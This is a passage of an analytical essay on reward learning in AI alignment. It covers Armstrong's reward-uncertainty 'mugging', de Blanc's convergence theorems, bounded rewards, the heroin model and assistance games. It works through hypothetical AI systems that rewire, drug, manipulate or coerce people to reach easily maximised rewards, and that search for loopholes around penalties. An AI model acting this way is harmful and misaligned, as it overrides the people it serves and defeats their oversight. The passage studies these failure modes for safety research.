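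Armstrong's reply depends on this freedom to assign large numbers. Suppose instead that every reward function runs from 0 to 1,000. An ordinary person might reach only 100 under R₀, because life is hard, while a rewired person reaches the full 1,000 under R₁. If the rewired life is worth 0 under R₀, the AI operates only if ε is greater than one in ten. For an ε of one in a million to be enough, the theoretical maximum would have to be more than a million times what an ordinary person reaches in practice. The reader's objection therefore holds if the designers have imposed a modest shared scale on the reward functions, and fails otherwise.

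Designers could easily fail to do so. Behaviour does not reveal the scale of a reward function, so a learner has no evidence against larger multiples of R₁. If the allowed set contains R₁ and the double of every member, it has no largest member. R_MAX then does not exist, and for any ε above zero, some multiple of R₁ is large enough to justify the surgery. Armstrong suggests normalising the rewards, perhaps by dividing each by its V*, but is not sure that this would always work.

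The size of Ω also depends on whose abilities count. The original post defines V*(R) as the expected value if the AI acts perfectly to maximise R, whereas the follow-up defines it as the expected value if the human does. Suppose a rewired person wants only to own stamps, and each stamp is worth one point. The person might collect 100,000 in a lifetime, but an AI with the same goal might print a trillion. If ε is one in a million, the person's collection adds 0.1 to the expected value of the surgery and the AI's adds a million. The original definition therefore partly answers the reader, because the AI could reach enormous scores even if each unit of success had an ordinary value.

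### Why ε need not shrink as the stakes rise

Bostrom's Pascal could have kept his wallet by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the original puzzle, proposes that the probability should fall in proportion to the size of the promised reward. If an offer ten times as large is ten times less likely to be genuine, its expected value is no higher, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

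This defence does not transfer easily to reward learning, because a single hypothesis can cover every possible R_MAX. The hypothesis is that, once rewired, the person wants whatever they pursue. It includes no particular reward function or large number. The AI can assign it a probability once and then search for the operation that scores highest under it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's formal version, ε also stays fixed while the AI searches through the substitutes.

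Pascal was wrong to use one probability for many different promises, but the AI considers one general claim about what people want. The AI also takes the mugger's role, because it knows ε before it chooses R_MAX.

A critic could reply that this claim is incomplete because it identifies what the rewired person wants but not how many points of the standard reward one point of the new reward is worth. Each exchange rate could count as a separate hypothesis. The AI would then have to divide ε among them, and the higher rates could get lower probabilities.

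Dividing ε helps only if the probabilities fall quickly enough. Suppose half of ε goes to a rate at which the surgery is worth 1,000, a quarter to one at which it is worth a million, an eighth to one at which it is worth a billion, and so on. If ε is one in a million, the third rate alone contributes 1/8 × 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 125 to the expected value of the surgery, more than the 100 from leaving the person alone. To prevent this, the probabilities would have to fall about as fast as the stakes rise, however high the stakes get.

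### Whether a preference for simplicity helps

A simplicity prior such as Solomonoff induction, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of description, does not make the probability fall fast enough to prevent the mugging. Suppose the twisted reward takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the standard one, which is a severe penalty. Then ε is about 10^−301, and Ω has to exceed about 10^303 when the ordinary life is worth 100 and the rewired life 0. But 9^9^9, read as 9 to the power of 9^9, has more than 369 million digits. A reward function that includes this number easily passes the threshold, and the five extra characters add only about 40 bits.

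*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* gives a similar example about the universe as a whole. A program reproduces all of the agent's observations so far, then calculates m^^^m in Knuth's arrow notation and simulates that many long, happy lives. Its length is a large constant plus about log m bits, so its prior probability is proportional to 1/m. The version with m = 3 is a third as probable as the version with m = 1, but it simulates 3^^^3 lives instead of one, and 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. The probability-weighted number of lives therefore grows without limit as m increases. The agent's observations don't count against any of these programs, because each program reproduces them all.

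The draft assumes that value is proportional to the number of happy lives. It leaves open whether a "leverage penalty" would help. This penalty assigns a lower probability to hypotheses in which one agent can affect a vast number of others.

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician with whom Yudkowsky had discussed the mugging in 2006, proved a general result. His first paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), represents the environment as an unknown function that takes a number, the agent's input, and returns another number, the outcome. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results. These probabilities never fall below a positive bound that a program can calculate.

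De Blanc shows that if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every untried input is undefined. The proof compares two rates of growth:

1. Choose an untried input k, and let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for k, ignoring those that never finish. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, a famous sequence that no program can calculate, and it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often.
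2. For each program that finishes, construct a hypothesis that fits the agent's data but, on k, returns an outcome with a utility at least as large in size as the program's output. The utilities of these hypotheses then keep up with B.
3. The lower bound on the probabilities is computable, so B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often. Each time, the utility multiplied by the probability is at least 1 in size.
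4. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge to a finite value.

Bounded utility functions always have convergent expected utilities, so a computable utility function has them exactly when it is bounded.

The second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the argument to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The utility function scores the whole infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions. If a program can find sequences with utilities above any given number, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If a program can also find sequences with utilities below any given number, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. These results hold after any finite amount of experience, so the agent cannot avoid the problem by learning more about its environment.

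De Blanc's agents know their utility function but are unsure about the world, whereas Armstrong's AI knows how the world works but is unsure about the reward. Neither of de Blanc's papers covers uncertainty about the reward, but their construction seems to carry over. We can replace the outcome that has a large utility with a reward function that assigns a large number to everything that happens after surgery. If the AI gives every computable reward function a probability based on simplicity, infinitely many of these functions will assign a reward larger than the reciprocal of their own probability. The expected value of surgery is then infinite, or undefined if the AI also considers the negatives of these functions, which are about equally simple. A simplicity prior over an unrestricted set of rewards therefore makes the problem worse.

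De Blanc's theorems are easy to overinterpret. In the 2011 discussion *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a poster offered an unbounded utility function with a finite expected value. Hypothesis number i had a probability of 3/4^i and a utility of at most 2^i, so the expected utility could not exceed 3. The sum is correct, but the poster left out most of the computable functions that fit the agent's data, and the theorem does not allow that. One commenter still thought the result was easy to "oversell", because it depends on calculating a lower bound on a hypothesis's probability without knowing whether the hypothesis makes sense.

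Another participant suggested giving zero probability to hypotheses supported only by the fact that nobody has ruled them out. One example was that the laws of physics always hold except on 21 October 2011. The twisted reward has a similar form, since it is the standard reward with an exception for one circumstance. But a change to the brain is a less arbitrary exception than a date. Someone who recovers from severe depression may want things they did not want before, and most people would accept these as the person's real wishes. An AI that gave zero probability to every such exception would misunderstand the recovered patient, so its designers would need a way to exclude R_MAX without excluding hypotheses that account for recovery.

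De Blanc lists other ways to avoid his result. The agent could consider fewer environments, or have a utility function that no program can compute. It could also care about the world itself and not only its perceptions, although its expected utility might still fail to converge. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

More recent work on ideal agents also stays within de Blanc's limits. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical agent that averages over every environment a program can describe. The original AIXI maximises a reward signal, while the extended version can pursue any continuous utility function over its history of actions and perceptions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for such an agent. Because the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each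 step, every continuous utility function is bounded.

A bound makes expected values finite, but it does not by itself prevent the surgery. Suppose the designers limit every reward function to a total of one billion points and the AI can reach that limit after operating. With ε at one in a million and a rewired life worth 0 under R_STA, the AI expects 1,000 points from surgery and 100 from leaving the person alone. The designers would have to set the limit at 100 million or lower to stop it from operating in this example.

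## Overriding when rewards are bounded or the human is irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann impose a much tighter limit than a billion points. In their paper, every reward function gives between −1 and 1 at each step, so the total over 1,000 steps must lie between −1,000 and 1,000. Suppose that a person's best possible life is worth 400 under the standard reward, and that surgery would leave them with a life worth 0 under that reward but 1,000 under a twisted one. If the AI gives the twisted reward a probability of one in a million, it expects 0.001 from the surgery and about 400 from leaving the person alone, so it leaves them alone.

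The AI may still have an incentive to override the person. An appendix to the paper shows that the person's mistakes can give the AI a reason for surgery, and Armstrong develops this point in *Rationalising humans*. A second, much weaker reason remains even if the person makes no mistakes.

### What the AI can choose

As before, an AI that operates expects

εV*(R_MAX) + (1 − ε)V(R_STA, π_MAX),

compared with V(R_STA, π_STA) if it leaves the person alone. Its choice of R_MAX sets both terms. When ε is tiny and rewards are bounded, the second term carries almost all the weight. The AI should therefore look for a substitute whose best policy also does well under the standard reward. One obvious candidate is the standard reward itself.

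The post's notation mistakenly attaches the probability ε to R_MAX instead of the twisted reward R′, which the argument requires. Some copies also misprint R_STA as R_MAX in the last of the three compatible pairs.

### Making an irrational person rational

Suppose the person could get a reward of 400 from their 1,000 steps but gets only 300 because they put things off, forget appointments and misjudge risks. The AI can set R_MAX = R_STA and rewire them to pursue their own standard reward perfectly. The twisted reward is then the same as the standard one, so the expected value of surgery is ε × 400 + (1 − ε) × 400 = 400. The AI gains 100 by operating, whatever the value of ε.

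In a subtitle, Armstrong calls this "another mugging, but not Pascal's", because it does not depend on an improbable hypothesis. The problem would remain even if the AI had learned the person's wishes perfectly and had no doubts about them. Armstrong concludes that the AI will always turn an imperfectly rational human into a rational maximiser if it can. Armstrong and Mindermann present the result as the darker side of an argument by Smitha Milli and colleagues that a robot should not blindly obey an irrational human.

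This operation lowers the person's regret under R_STA from 100 to 0, so measuring regret would not reveal anything wrong with it. By that measure, leaving the person alone counts as the override, as with the absent-minded sandwich. The appendix still calls the surgery overriding, in the everyday sense that the AI takes over the person's policy.

The result depends partly on the AI in the model having few options besides rewiring the person. A real assistant could send reminders, explain risks or do some of the work itself. If this help raised the person's total from 300 to 380, surgery would add only 20. But the AI would still have a motive to operate unless help raised the total to the full 400, and an AI that can rewire a brain may find surgery easier than persuading someone to keep appointments.

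The shortfall of 100 is also only as reliable as the AI's account of what the person wants. Suppose the AI treats someone's long, aimless walks as a planning error that loses them 30 points, when the walks are among the things they value most. The surgery would remove the walks, and the AI would record an improvement. Because the AI's normative assumptions determine what counts as a mistake, an error in them would become part of the person's new personality.

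### Making a rational person easy to please

If the person is already perfectly rational, rewiring them to pursue R_STA gains nothing, since both options are worth 400. Armstrong and Mindermann think it "very plausible" that the AI can find something better. The AI needs a substitute reward function that is very easy to maximise and whose best policy loses little reward under R_STA. Our construction below shows that their set of reward functions always contains one, unless the person already receives the maximum reward at every step.

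At each step, let

R_MAX = (1 − δ) + δR_STA,

where δ is a small positive number. If δ is 0.01, a step that scores −1 under the standard reward scores 0.98 under the substitute, a step that scores 0 scores 0.99, and a perfect step still scores 1. All these scores lie within the permitted range. The order of better and worse has not changed either, so over a fixed number of steps the best policy for R_MAX is also the best policy for R_STA.

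The rewired person therefore still earns 400 under the standard reward but 1,000 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 400 = 994 under the substitute. With ε at one in a million, the AI expects 0.000001 × 994 + 0.999999 × 400 = 400.000594 from operating and 400 from abstaining, so it operates.

| δ | Value the rewired person attains under R_MAX | Expected gain from surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 700 | 0.0003 |
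| 0.1 | 940 | 0.00054 |
| 0.01 | 994 | 0.000594 |

The gain approaches 0.0006 as δ shrinks, and no other substitute can exceed this, because the first term of the AI's calculation is at most ε × 1,000 and the second is at most (1 − ε) × 400. At δ = 0 every step would score 1 whatever the person did, so the person would no longer have a reason to behave well under R_STA. The AI would therefore keep δ very small but above zero. The gain is positive for every ε above zero.

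The rewired person behaves exactly as before and keeps the same priorities, but their new reward function rates every moment as nearly perfect. Regret under R_STA is 0 both before and after, so this surgery does not count as overriding under the formal definition either.

Behaviour reveals neither the scale of a reward function nor a constant added to it. A constant added everywhere would be harmless, because it would add the same amount to each of the AI's options. But the twisted reward adds the constant only after surgery, so the AI can get it only by performing the surgery.

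A critic could object that this gain comes from an arbitrary constant, since a person who scores an ordinary afternoon at 0.99 may be no different from one who scores it at 0. This is a good reason to distrust the AI's calculation, but the AI will act on it unless the designers remove such constants, perhaps by rescaling the reward functions.

If the person is irrational, the AI can act on both motives at once by rewiring them to pursue (1 − δ) + δR_STA. This gives the person the full 400 under the standard reward and adds the extra 0.0006, so the AI slightly prefers it to rewiring them to pursue R_STA alone.

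### A price on being rewired

Most people would object to both operations, but the model does not represent this objection. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the standard reward to the rewired person by ignoring the label that records whether the AI has intervened. The same events therefore receive the same reward with or without surgery, which amounts to assuming that the person does not mind the surgery.

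Suppose instead that being rewired lowers the person's standard reward by a cost C. The twisted reward does not include this cost, because after surgery it consists only of R_MAX. If the person is rational and the substitute leaves their behaviour unchanged, the AI operates only if

εV*(R_MAX) + (1 − ε)(V*(R_STA) − C) > V*(R_STA),

which rearranges to

ε(V*(R_MAX) − V*(R_STA)) > (1 − ε)C.

With ε at one in a million, the left side is at most 0.000001 × (1,000 − 400) = 0.0006. Any C above about 0.0006 therefore prevents the surgery, and that threshold is less than a thousandth of the value of one perfect step. If rewards could reach a million per step, the attainable total would be close to a billion, and C would have to be about 1,000 to prevent it. The person would have to dislike being rewired two and a half times as much as they value their best life.

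The same calculation gives the cost that protects the person who achieves only 300 of a possible 400.

| Person | Highest reward per step | C must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, achieves 400 | 1 | about 0.0006 |
| Irrational, achieves 300 | 1 | about 100 |
| Rational, achieves 400 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000 |
| Irrational, achieves 300 | 1,000,000 | about 1,100 |

When the limit is 1, the person's mistakes give the AI a motive more than 160,000 times as strong as the improbable hypothesis does. When the limit is a million, the improbable hypothesis accounts for about 1,000 of the 1,100. A low limit therefore almost eliminates the Pascalian part of the problem but does not affect the part that comes from irrationality.

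The bound also lets designers calculate how strong an objection must be, whereas without a bound no finite objection is strong enough. They still have to make sure the learned reward function includes the objection. If it does, the AI can be much less sure of the standard reward and still leave a rational person alone. With C = 10 and a limit of 1 per step, the AI operates only if ε exceeds 10/610, or about 1.6 per cent.

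Limiting the reward at each step does not limit the total, which grows with the number of steps. Suppose one step lasts a second and the person's best life averages 0.4 per step. With ε at one in a million, the potential gain from surgery grows by up to 0.0000006 every second. If the person minds only the moment of the operation, the objection lowers the reward at one step by at most 2, from 1 to −1. The potential gain overtakes that loss after about 3.3 million steps, or 39 days. If the person instead objects to every moment of living rewired, a loss of slightly more than 0.0000006 per step is enough to deter the AI, however long they live.

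### Whether a wish not to be coerced can be a reward

Armstrong says in the follow-up post that making someone a better maximiser of R_STA would be fine if R_STA fully captured their preferences. But many people value their own identity and the absence of coercion, and he finds it hard to see how a reward could capture these values. He ends by asking whether one could encode "don't force me into becoming a mindless outsourcer".

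In the formal model, the answer is easy because the criteria for the label are fixed in advance, and the designers can subtract C wherever the label is 1. In the real world, the AI has to judge which changes to a person count as rewiring, and many cases are less clear than brain surgery. For example, a course of therapy, a year at university or a long argument may leave someone with different wishes and better judgement.

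The usual form of a reward function may also be too narrow. The reward functions in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper are Markovian, meaning that they score only the current state and action. Coercion seems to depend partly on what could have happened, such as whether the person would have acted differently if they had wanted something else. A label recording that surgery took place doesn't show whether the person could still have chosen otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that a single Markovian reward cannot express most tasks in a class they call modal, after the logicians' term for possibility and necessity. A wish to keep real alternatives open looks like a modal task.

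Milder forms of influence are even harder to define. *How much can value learning be disentangled* compares manipulation with explanation. A well-meaning expert simplifies, leaves out details and emphasises whatever will help the listener follow, and so does a clever manipulator. Truthfulness doesn't separate them either, since someone can mislead by choosing the order of true statements. They still differ in whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better, but an AI rewarded for that result has a motive to produce particular states of mind.

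According to the post, there is still some value in banning extreme practices such as brain surgery, which is easy to name. The post also recommends giving the AI values close to human ones, so that it has less reason to manipulate anyone. This does not help with the irrational person, because the AI already shares that person's values, except for the objection to coercion.

Another approach measures influence against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews attempts to define manipulation and discusses Max Harms's proposal to penalise any change in a person's values relative to that baseline. Harms acknowledges that the penalty would also discourage the AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome, even by talking about the history of philosophy. The essay objects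 that plain facts can change what someone wants, though a later note concedes that this may overstate the problem.

The essay also considers an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. It rejects this because a good teacher has to care whether the pupil understands, and understanding affects desires. The essay suggests that manipulation probably has no definition precise enough for an AI to use. People ordinarily think someone has been manipulated when their action traces back to another person's free will instead of their own. But every human decision has earlier causes, and this distinction makes less sense the better an AI can predict a person.

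*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* applies the do-nothing baseline to whole policies. Under one of the eight objectives it compares, the AI must not make the person's reward function develop differently than it would have without the AI. Doing nothing is then the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples. The rule might also fail to prohibit the first operation in this section, since surgery that improved only someone's planning would leave their reward function unchanged.

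A less restrictive test in the same paper permits the AI's policy only if it scores at least as highly as inaction under every reward function the person might come to have. C determines whether this test would stop an AI from rationalising someone. If R_STA leaves out the objection to coercion, surgery is worth 400 and inaction 300, so the test permits surgery. Including the objection, with a C of 150, lowers the value of surgery to 250, so the test forbids it.

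The paper also shows that a correct reward function can lead an AI to change the person whose preferences it describes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that maximises his original reward function urges him to become a poet and then keeps him one, even though each step is worth −10 by his new standards. The reward function captures his ambition correctly, but if he also cares about remaining someone who endorses his own life, it has to include that wish separately.

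Designers could instead try to remove the AI's motive without describing what is wrong with coercion. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses ways to make an agent's rewards depend on an event without giving it a reason to make the event more or less likely. In the irrational person's case, a correction of −100 after surgery would make the two options equal. The paper also aims for "effective disbelief", where an agent behaves as if an event could never happen. An AI that behaved as if surgery were impossible would have no reason to plan it. Neither method requires designers to assign a value to personal identity, but they still have to specify which event they mean.

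A reader commenting on the follow-up post explains why an imperfect specification is dangerous. The reader writes that an AI will not turn someone into "a highly-competent zombie" if it really understands that they don't want this. But the reader adds that the AI's search for the best action is also a search for loopholes in its model of that person's preferences, and that one can only hope it finds none.

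Suppose, using our own numbers, that the AI can gain 100 by performing brain surgery on the irrational person, 95 by implanting a device that steers their attention, or 80 through years of carefully planned persuasion. If the designers put a penalty of 150 on brain surgery, the AI chooses the implant. If they then put the same penalty on implants, it turns to persuasion. Each new penalty reduces the AI's gain, but the AI still has a motive to override the person as long as one method's gain exceeds its penalty.

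Even a very accurate model of the person's objections may not be enough. If the AI can consider 1,000 methods and its model has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of correctly estimating the person's objection to each one, the chance that it estimates all of them correctly is only about 37 per cent. A single mistake can lead the AI to choose a method the person would object to, and because it chooses the method with the highest score, it will tend to find the mistakes that make a method look too good.

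Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern, in which penalising one kind of misbehaviour leads to another kind that needs a new penalty. The article advises against building an AI to maximise happiness by any method its designers have not already excluded. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the real example of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, after rule changes excluded one of its strategies, Eurisko found a new one close to it.

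The post discusses whether an AI could learn restrictions from examples, so that designers would not have to list them all. Given enough sample prohibitions, it might infer very different ones that nobody had written down, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. It might also infer that people object to being rewired by methods they have never heard of. But the post leaves open whether an AI can learn such restrictions from people without also learning to manipulate its teachers.

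## Whether a consistent Bayesian learner would manipulate anyone

An AI that learns from people's answers can often influence those answers. If one answer would give it a reward function that is easy to maximise, it seems to have a motive to get that answer by trickery, drugs or force. Critics reply that a consistent Bayesian learner has no such motive, because it would know that a forced answer was worthless as evidence. Armstrong debated this point with several of them between 2016 and 2020, starting from a model of an AI that forces heroin on someone.

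### The 2016 heroin model

In Armstrong's post *Heroin model*, an AI can force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person then strongly seeks out heroin, seeks it out, shows indifference, avoids it or strongly avoids it. These actions have almost no value in themselves and matter only because they reveal what the person wants.

The AI considers 25 reward functions. Five are simple and range from a strong wish for heroin to a strong dislike of it. In the other 20, which are compound, the person's attitude depends on whether the AI forced the drug on them. A strong dislike is worth −2 if the AI forces the drug and 2 if it abstains, while a mild dislike is worth −1 and 1. Under one compound function, the person strongly wants heroin once forced to take it but otherwise mildly prefers to avoid it, so forcing is worth 2 and abstaining is worth 1.

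At first the AI knows little about people. It gives a probability of 45 per cent to a strong dislike of heroin, 45 per cent to a mild dislike and 10 per cent to everything else. Even if that last 10 per cent favoured heroin as strongly as possible, forcing the person to take it would have an expected value of 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15, against 1.15 for not doing so, so the AI leaves the person alone.

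The AI then learns to predict that someone forced to take heroin will strongly seek out more, while someone left alone will mildly avoid it. It also assumes that people are perfectly rational, so their actions always match their wishes. Only one of the 25 reward functions now fits, the compound one worth 2 for forcing and 1 for abstaining. The AI therefore forces the drug on the person, so better predictions have made it behave worse.

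The fault lies in the assumed link between reward and behaviour. Suppose we keep the same prior over rewards and the same facts about people, but use a more accurate link, under which forced heroin makes anyone crave more, whatever they wanted before. The craving then gives no information about the person's wishes. Their mild avoidance when left alone still does, and it leaves five candidates: a mild dislike of heroin in all circumstances, and four compound functions that include a mild dislike in the absence of force. If the AI had spread the remaining 10 per cent of its prior evenly over the other 23 functions, it would now be about 96 per cent sure of the plain mild dislike. By our calculation, forcing heroin on the person would be worth about −0.95, and not forcing it would be worth 1.

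The AI cannot discover its mistake by watching people in either the 2016 version or Armstrong's 2017 version, but it considers the correct account of the injection only in the 2017 version.

A reader of the 2016 post objected that the model does not determine what the AI will do. If we subtract 1,000 from the reward for everything that happens after force, the person's predicted behaviour stays the same, because the person never chooses whether the AI uses force. But forcing is now worth −998, so the AI abstains. Armstrong agreed that reward functions need some normalisation before an AI compares them, and explained that he had treated the strength of the craving as a measure of the reward. The reader asked why a craving should be evidence of high reward with heroin rather than misery without it. This is a fair criticism of the numbers 2 and 1, but it gives little reassurance, because the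 AI would spare the person only because its prior happened to favour low constants.

### Conservation of expected evidence

In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued more broadly that an AI maximising a learned reward will push its own learning towards whatever is easiest to maximise, even if it learns by inverse reinforcement learning or its cooperative version, CIRL. Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor, two AI safety researchers, disputed this in the comments.

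Their argument rests on conservation of expected evidence, a consequence of the rules of probability. For a hypothesis H and possible observations e,

P(H) = Σ P(e) P(H | e).

A consistent agent's belief in H before an observation must equal the average of the beliefs it might hold afterward, weighted by how likely each observation is. It can therefore expect to learn something, but it cannot expect to become more convinced of H. Christiano pointed out that for an AI learning about values, this holds whatever the AI does, as long as its actions do not cause those values. The simplest way to meet this condition is to treat the person's preferences as fixed before the AI's first action.

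An earlier Arbital post by Christiano shows what can go wrong otherwise. A robot has to deliver an item and is 60 per cent sure that the user wants it at home and 40 per cent sure that the user wants it at the office. The right destination is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch and could correct the robot. A naive robot maximises the reward function that currently looks most likely, which favours home delivery. Under that function, a correction could only lower the reward, so the robot takes a detour to avoid the user.

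Christiano's remedy is to define the robot's goal as satisfying a fixed preference that is unknown at first but that the robot will learn more about. Under this definition, avoiding the user has an expected value of 0.6, and meeting them has an expected value of 1, since the robot will then deliver to the right place whichever one the user prefers. Bribing the user to ask for home delivery gains nothing, because the robot knows that a bribed user would say "home" whatever they preferred, so its confidence stays at 60 per cent.

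Taylor applied the same reasoning to heroin. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a person likes heroin, and an injection is worth 5 if they do and −5 if they don't. The AI assumes that people report their tastes correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they have taken the drug. TheVM probability that the person will say they like heroin is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44 per cent. A positive answer would raise the AI's estimate that they like heroin to about 73 per cent, and a negative one would lower it to about 14 per cent. The average of these estimates, weighted by the probability of each answer, is still 40 per cent. The injection has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the AI can learn just as much by asking the person while they are sober, so it does not inject.

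Armstrong replied that his AI can predict what a person injected with heroin will say, whereas Taylor's makes a false prediction. His AI concludes that people like heroin under some condition that holds when the AI has forced it on them, not that they like it in general. He gave the example of someone who reports being maximally happy with a gun pointed at them. Under a sensible model of people, this is a lie, but an AI that assumes people are rational and honest infers that they enjoy being threatened.

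Taylor suspected that Armstrong was combining two inconsistent models, an accurate one for predicting people and a poor one for interpreting them. Armstrong denied that they were inconsistent, since a compound reward makes the interpretation match the prediction. Christiano still thought it odd to keep the models separate. He had asked for a single agent that would manipulate its own learning, and wrote: "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior."

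The heroin model does not meet Christiano's challenge. Once the AI can predict people, it is certain of the compound reward function, and it stays certain whether or not it forces the drug on the person. Expected evidence is therefore conserved, and the AI's actions do not steer its learning. The AI gives the person heroin because of its fixed, mistaken belief that the person wants it. Christiano and Taylor were right that the AI has no motive to change its own beliefs, but this does not protect the person, as Armstrong correctly argued.

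### Assistance games

The assistance game is a formal setting in which preferences are fixed in the way Christiano recommends. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 as CIRL. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a version in which a human and a robot try to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ).

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and γ discounts later rewards. The parameter θ encodes what the human wants. Its value is fixed at the start, and only the human knows it. The robot is rewarded for satisfying θ, so its best policy is to learn about θ and act on what it learns.

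In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong considers a robot whose first action can manipulate the human, for example with drugs or propaganda. In a standard assistance game, the reward at each step depends only on θ, the current state and the current actions, so it can't depend on an earlier manipulation unless the state records that manipulation. If designers allow rewards over whole histories, the robot can conclude that the human has always had a compound reward, with one part that applies if the human is manipulated and another that applies if not, and is signalling it rationally. The robot is then "technically immune to bias issues", since it only updates its beliefs about θ, but it will still manipulate the human whenever the part that applies after manipulation is easier to maximise.

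The debate resumed in 2020 under Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* He argued that a prior over preferences is little use without a "bridging law", a rule connecting preferences to behaviour. In CIRL, the usual bridging law is that people know their reward function and pursue it with some random error. Armstrong thought that drugging someone could be the best policy under that law.

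Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that deliberate rigging needs two separate systems. One is an estimator, which observes the human and updates its beliefs about the reward using a crude model of human behaviour. The other is an actor, which has an accurate model of the world and tries to get the highest score from the estimator. The actor can predict that the estimator will misread a drugged person, and exploits this. An assistance game doesn't have this division, because the same agent estimates the reward and chooses the action.

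Taylor's numbers show the difference. The table is our own calculation and assumes that an injected person always claims to like heroin.

| Design | What it expects an injected person to say | Value it assigns to injecting |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate actor with a naive estimator | That they like heroin, for certain | about 2.3 |
| One agent that trusts answers too much | That they like heroin, with probability 44 per cent | −1 |
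| One agent that knows the drug dictates the answer | That they like heroin, for certain | −1 |

The actor injects because a positive answer will raise the estimator's confidence to 73 per cent, which makes the injection worth about 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5. Neither unified agent expects to gain from the answer. Shah acknowledged that an agent of the second kind could still go wrong. It might inject someone to find out whether they like heroin, believe the answer and give them much more, though it would not have planned to deceive itself.

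Developers often partly separate the actor from the estimator by training a model of human preferences and then optimising an assistant against it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 32 responses to each of 360 prompts written to elicit responses that could disempower the user. A standard preference model sometimes ranked such responses above harmless alternatives. The preference model did not update during the test, so the responses could exploit its errors but could not rig its learning.

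In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong replied to Shah that an AI can drug someone without any part of the AI being deceived. Suppose the whole agent learns that people refuse heroin if asked first but ask for more once they have had it. If the agent also assumes that people know what they want, it needs a reward function that explains both behaviors. One such function rewards heroin only when the injection comes before the question. Once the agent accepts that function, it estimates that it should inject first, and it acts on that estimate.

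Armstrong argues that banning compound reward functions would not work because many ordinary preferences are conditional. People want food when they are hungry but not when they are full. A patient may want an operation only if they have consented to it, and an AI that shares this preference has a reason to seek their consent, which it might do by honest explanation or by pressure. Someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries might come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let an AI gently argue for trying one, although this is formally no different from forcing heroin on someone who will later want it.

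Armstrong also thought that consistent Bayesian reasoning could make matters worse. A cruder AI could follow a rule against drawing conclusions from anything it had forced on a person, but a Bayesian AI has to explain the effects of force as soon as it can predict them, even if it never uses force.

Shah replied that he had claimed only that the best policy for an assistance game does not rig the learning relative to that game's own prior. He did not believe that every assistance game was safe, and he agreed that considering all reward functions while assuming human rationality would probably be unsafe. Armstrong accepted this and added a note saying he had misunderstood. They no longer disagreed about the heroin example, which both could describe as a bad prior or a bad bridging law.

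Recent work confirms that much depends on the bridging law, even in harmless tasks. In Lazarski and Fisac's example, a human and a robot take turns building one of two block shapes. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for a human who wants shape A and one of two equally good moves for a human who wants shape B. If the robot assumes that the human plans as though working alone, seeing a block placed at the side raises its belief in A from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). A prior of 0.3 rises only to about 0.46, so the robot keeps building B. Placing the block on top would confirm B. Whenever the prior for A is below one third, a human who wants A can't do anything at that point to stop the robot from building B.

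Lazarski and Fisac's solution is for the robot to assume that the human chooses moves partly to teach it. In a class of games that includes this one, the robot can then learn the goal from a single move. But the human still has to know the goal, and the goal has to stay the same.

Other researchers are making assistance games larger or more realistic. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales them to about 10^400 possible reward parameters, where several earlier studies used around ten or fewer. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the robot is uncertain about the human's rationality as well as their tastes, so it can consider more than one bridging law. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the human sees a hidden state of the world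 and the assistant sees only the human's actions. Its algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the value of the best joint policy in hindsight, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a higher fraction is computationally intractable. None of these results shows that the reward functions in the game describe what people want.

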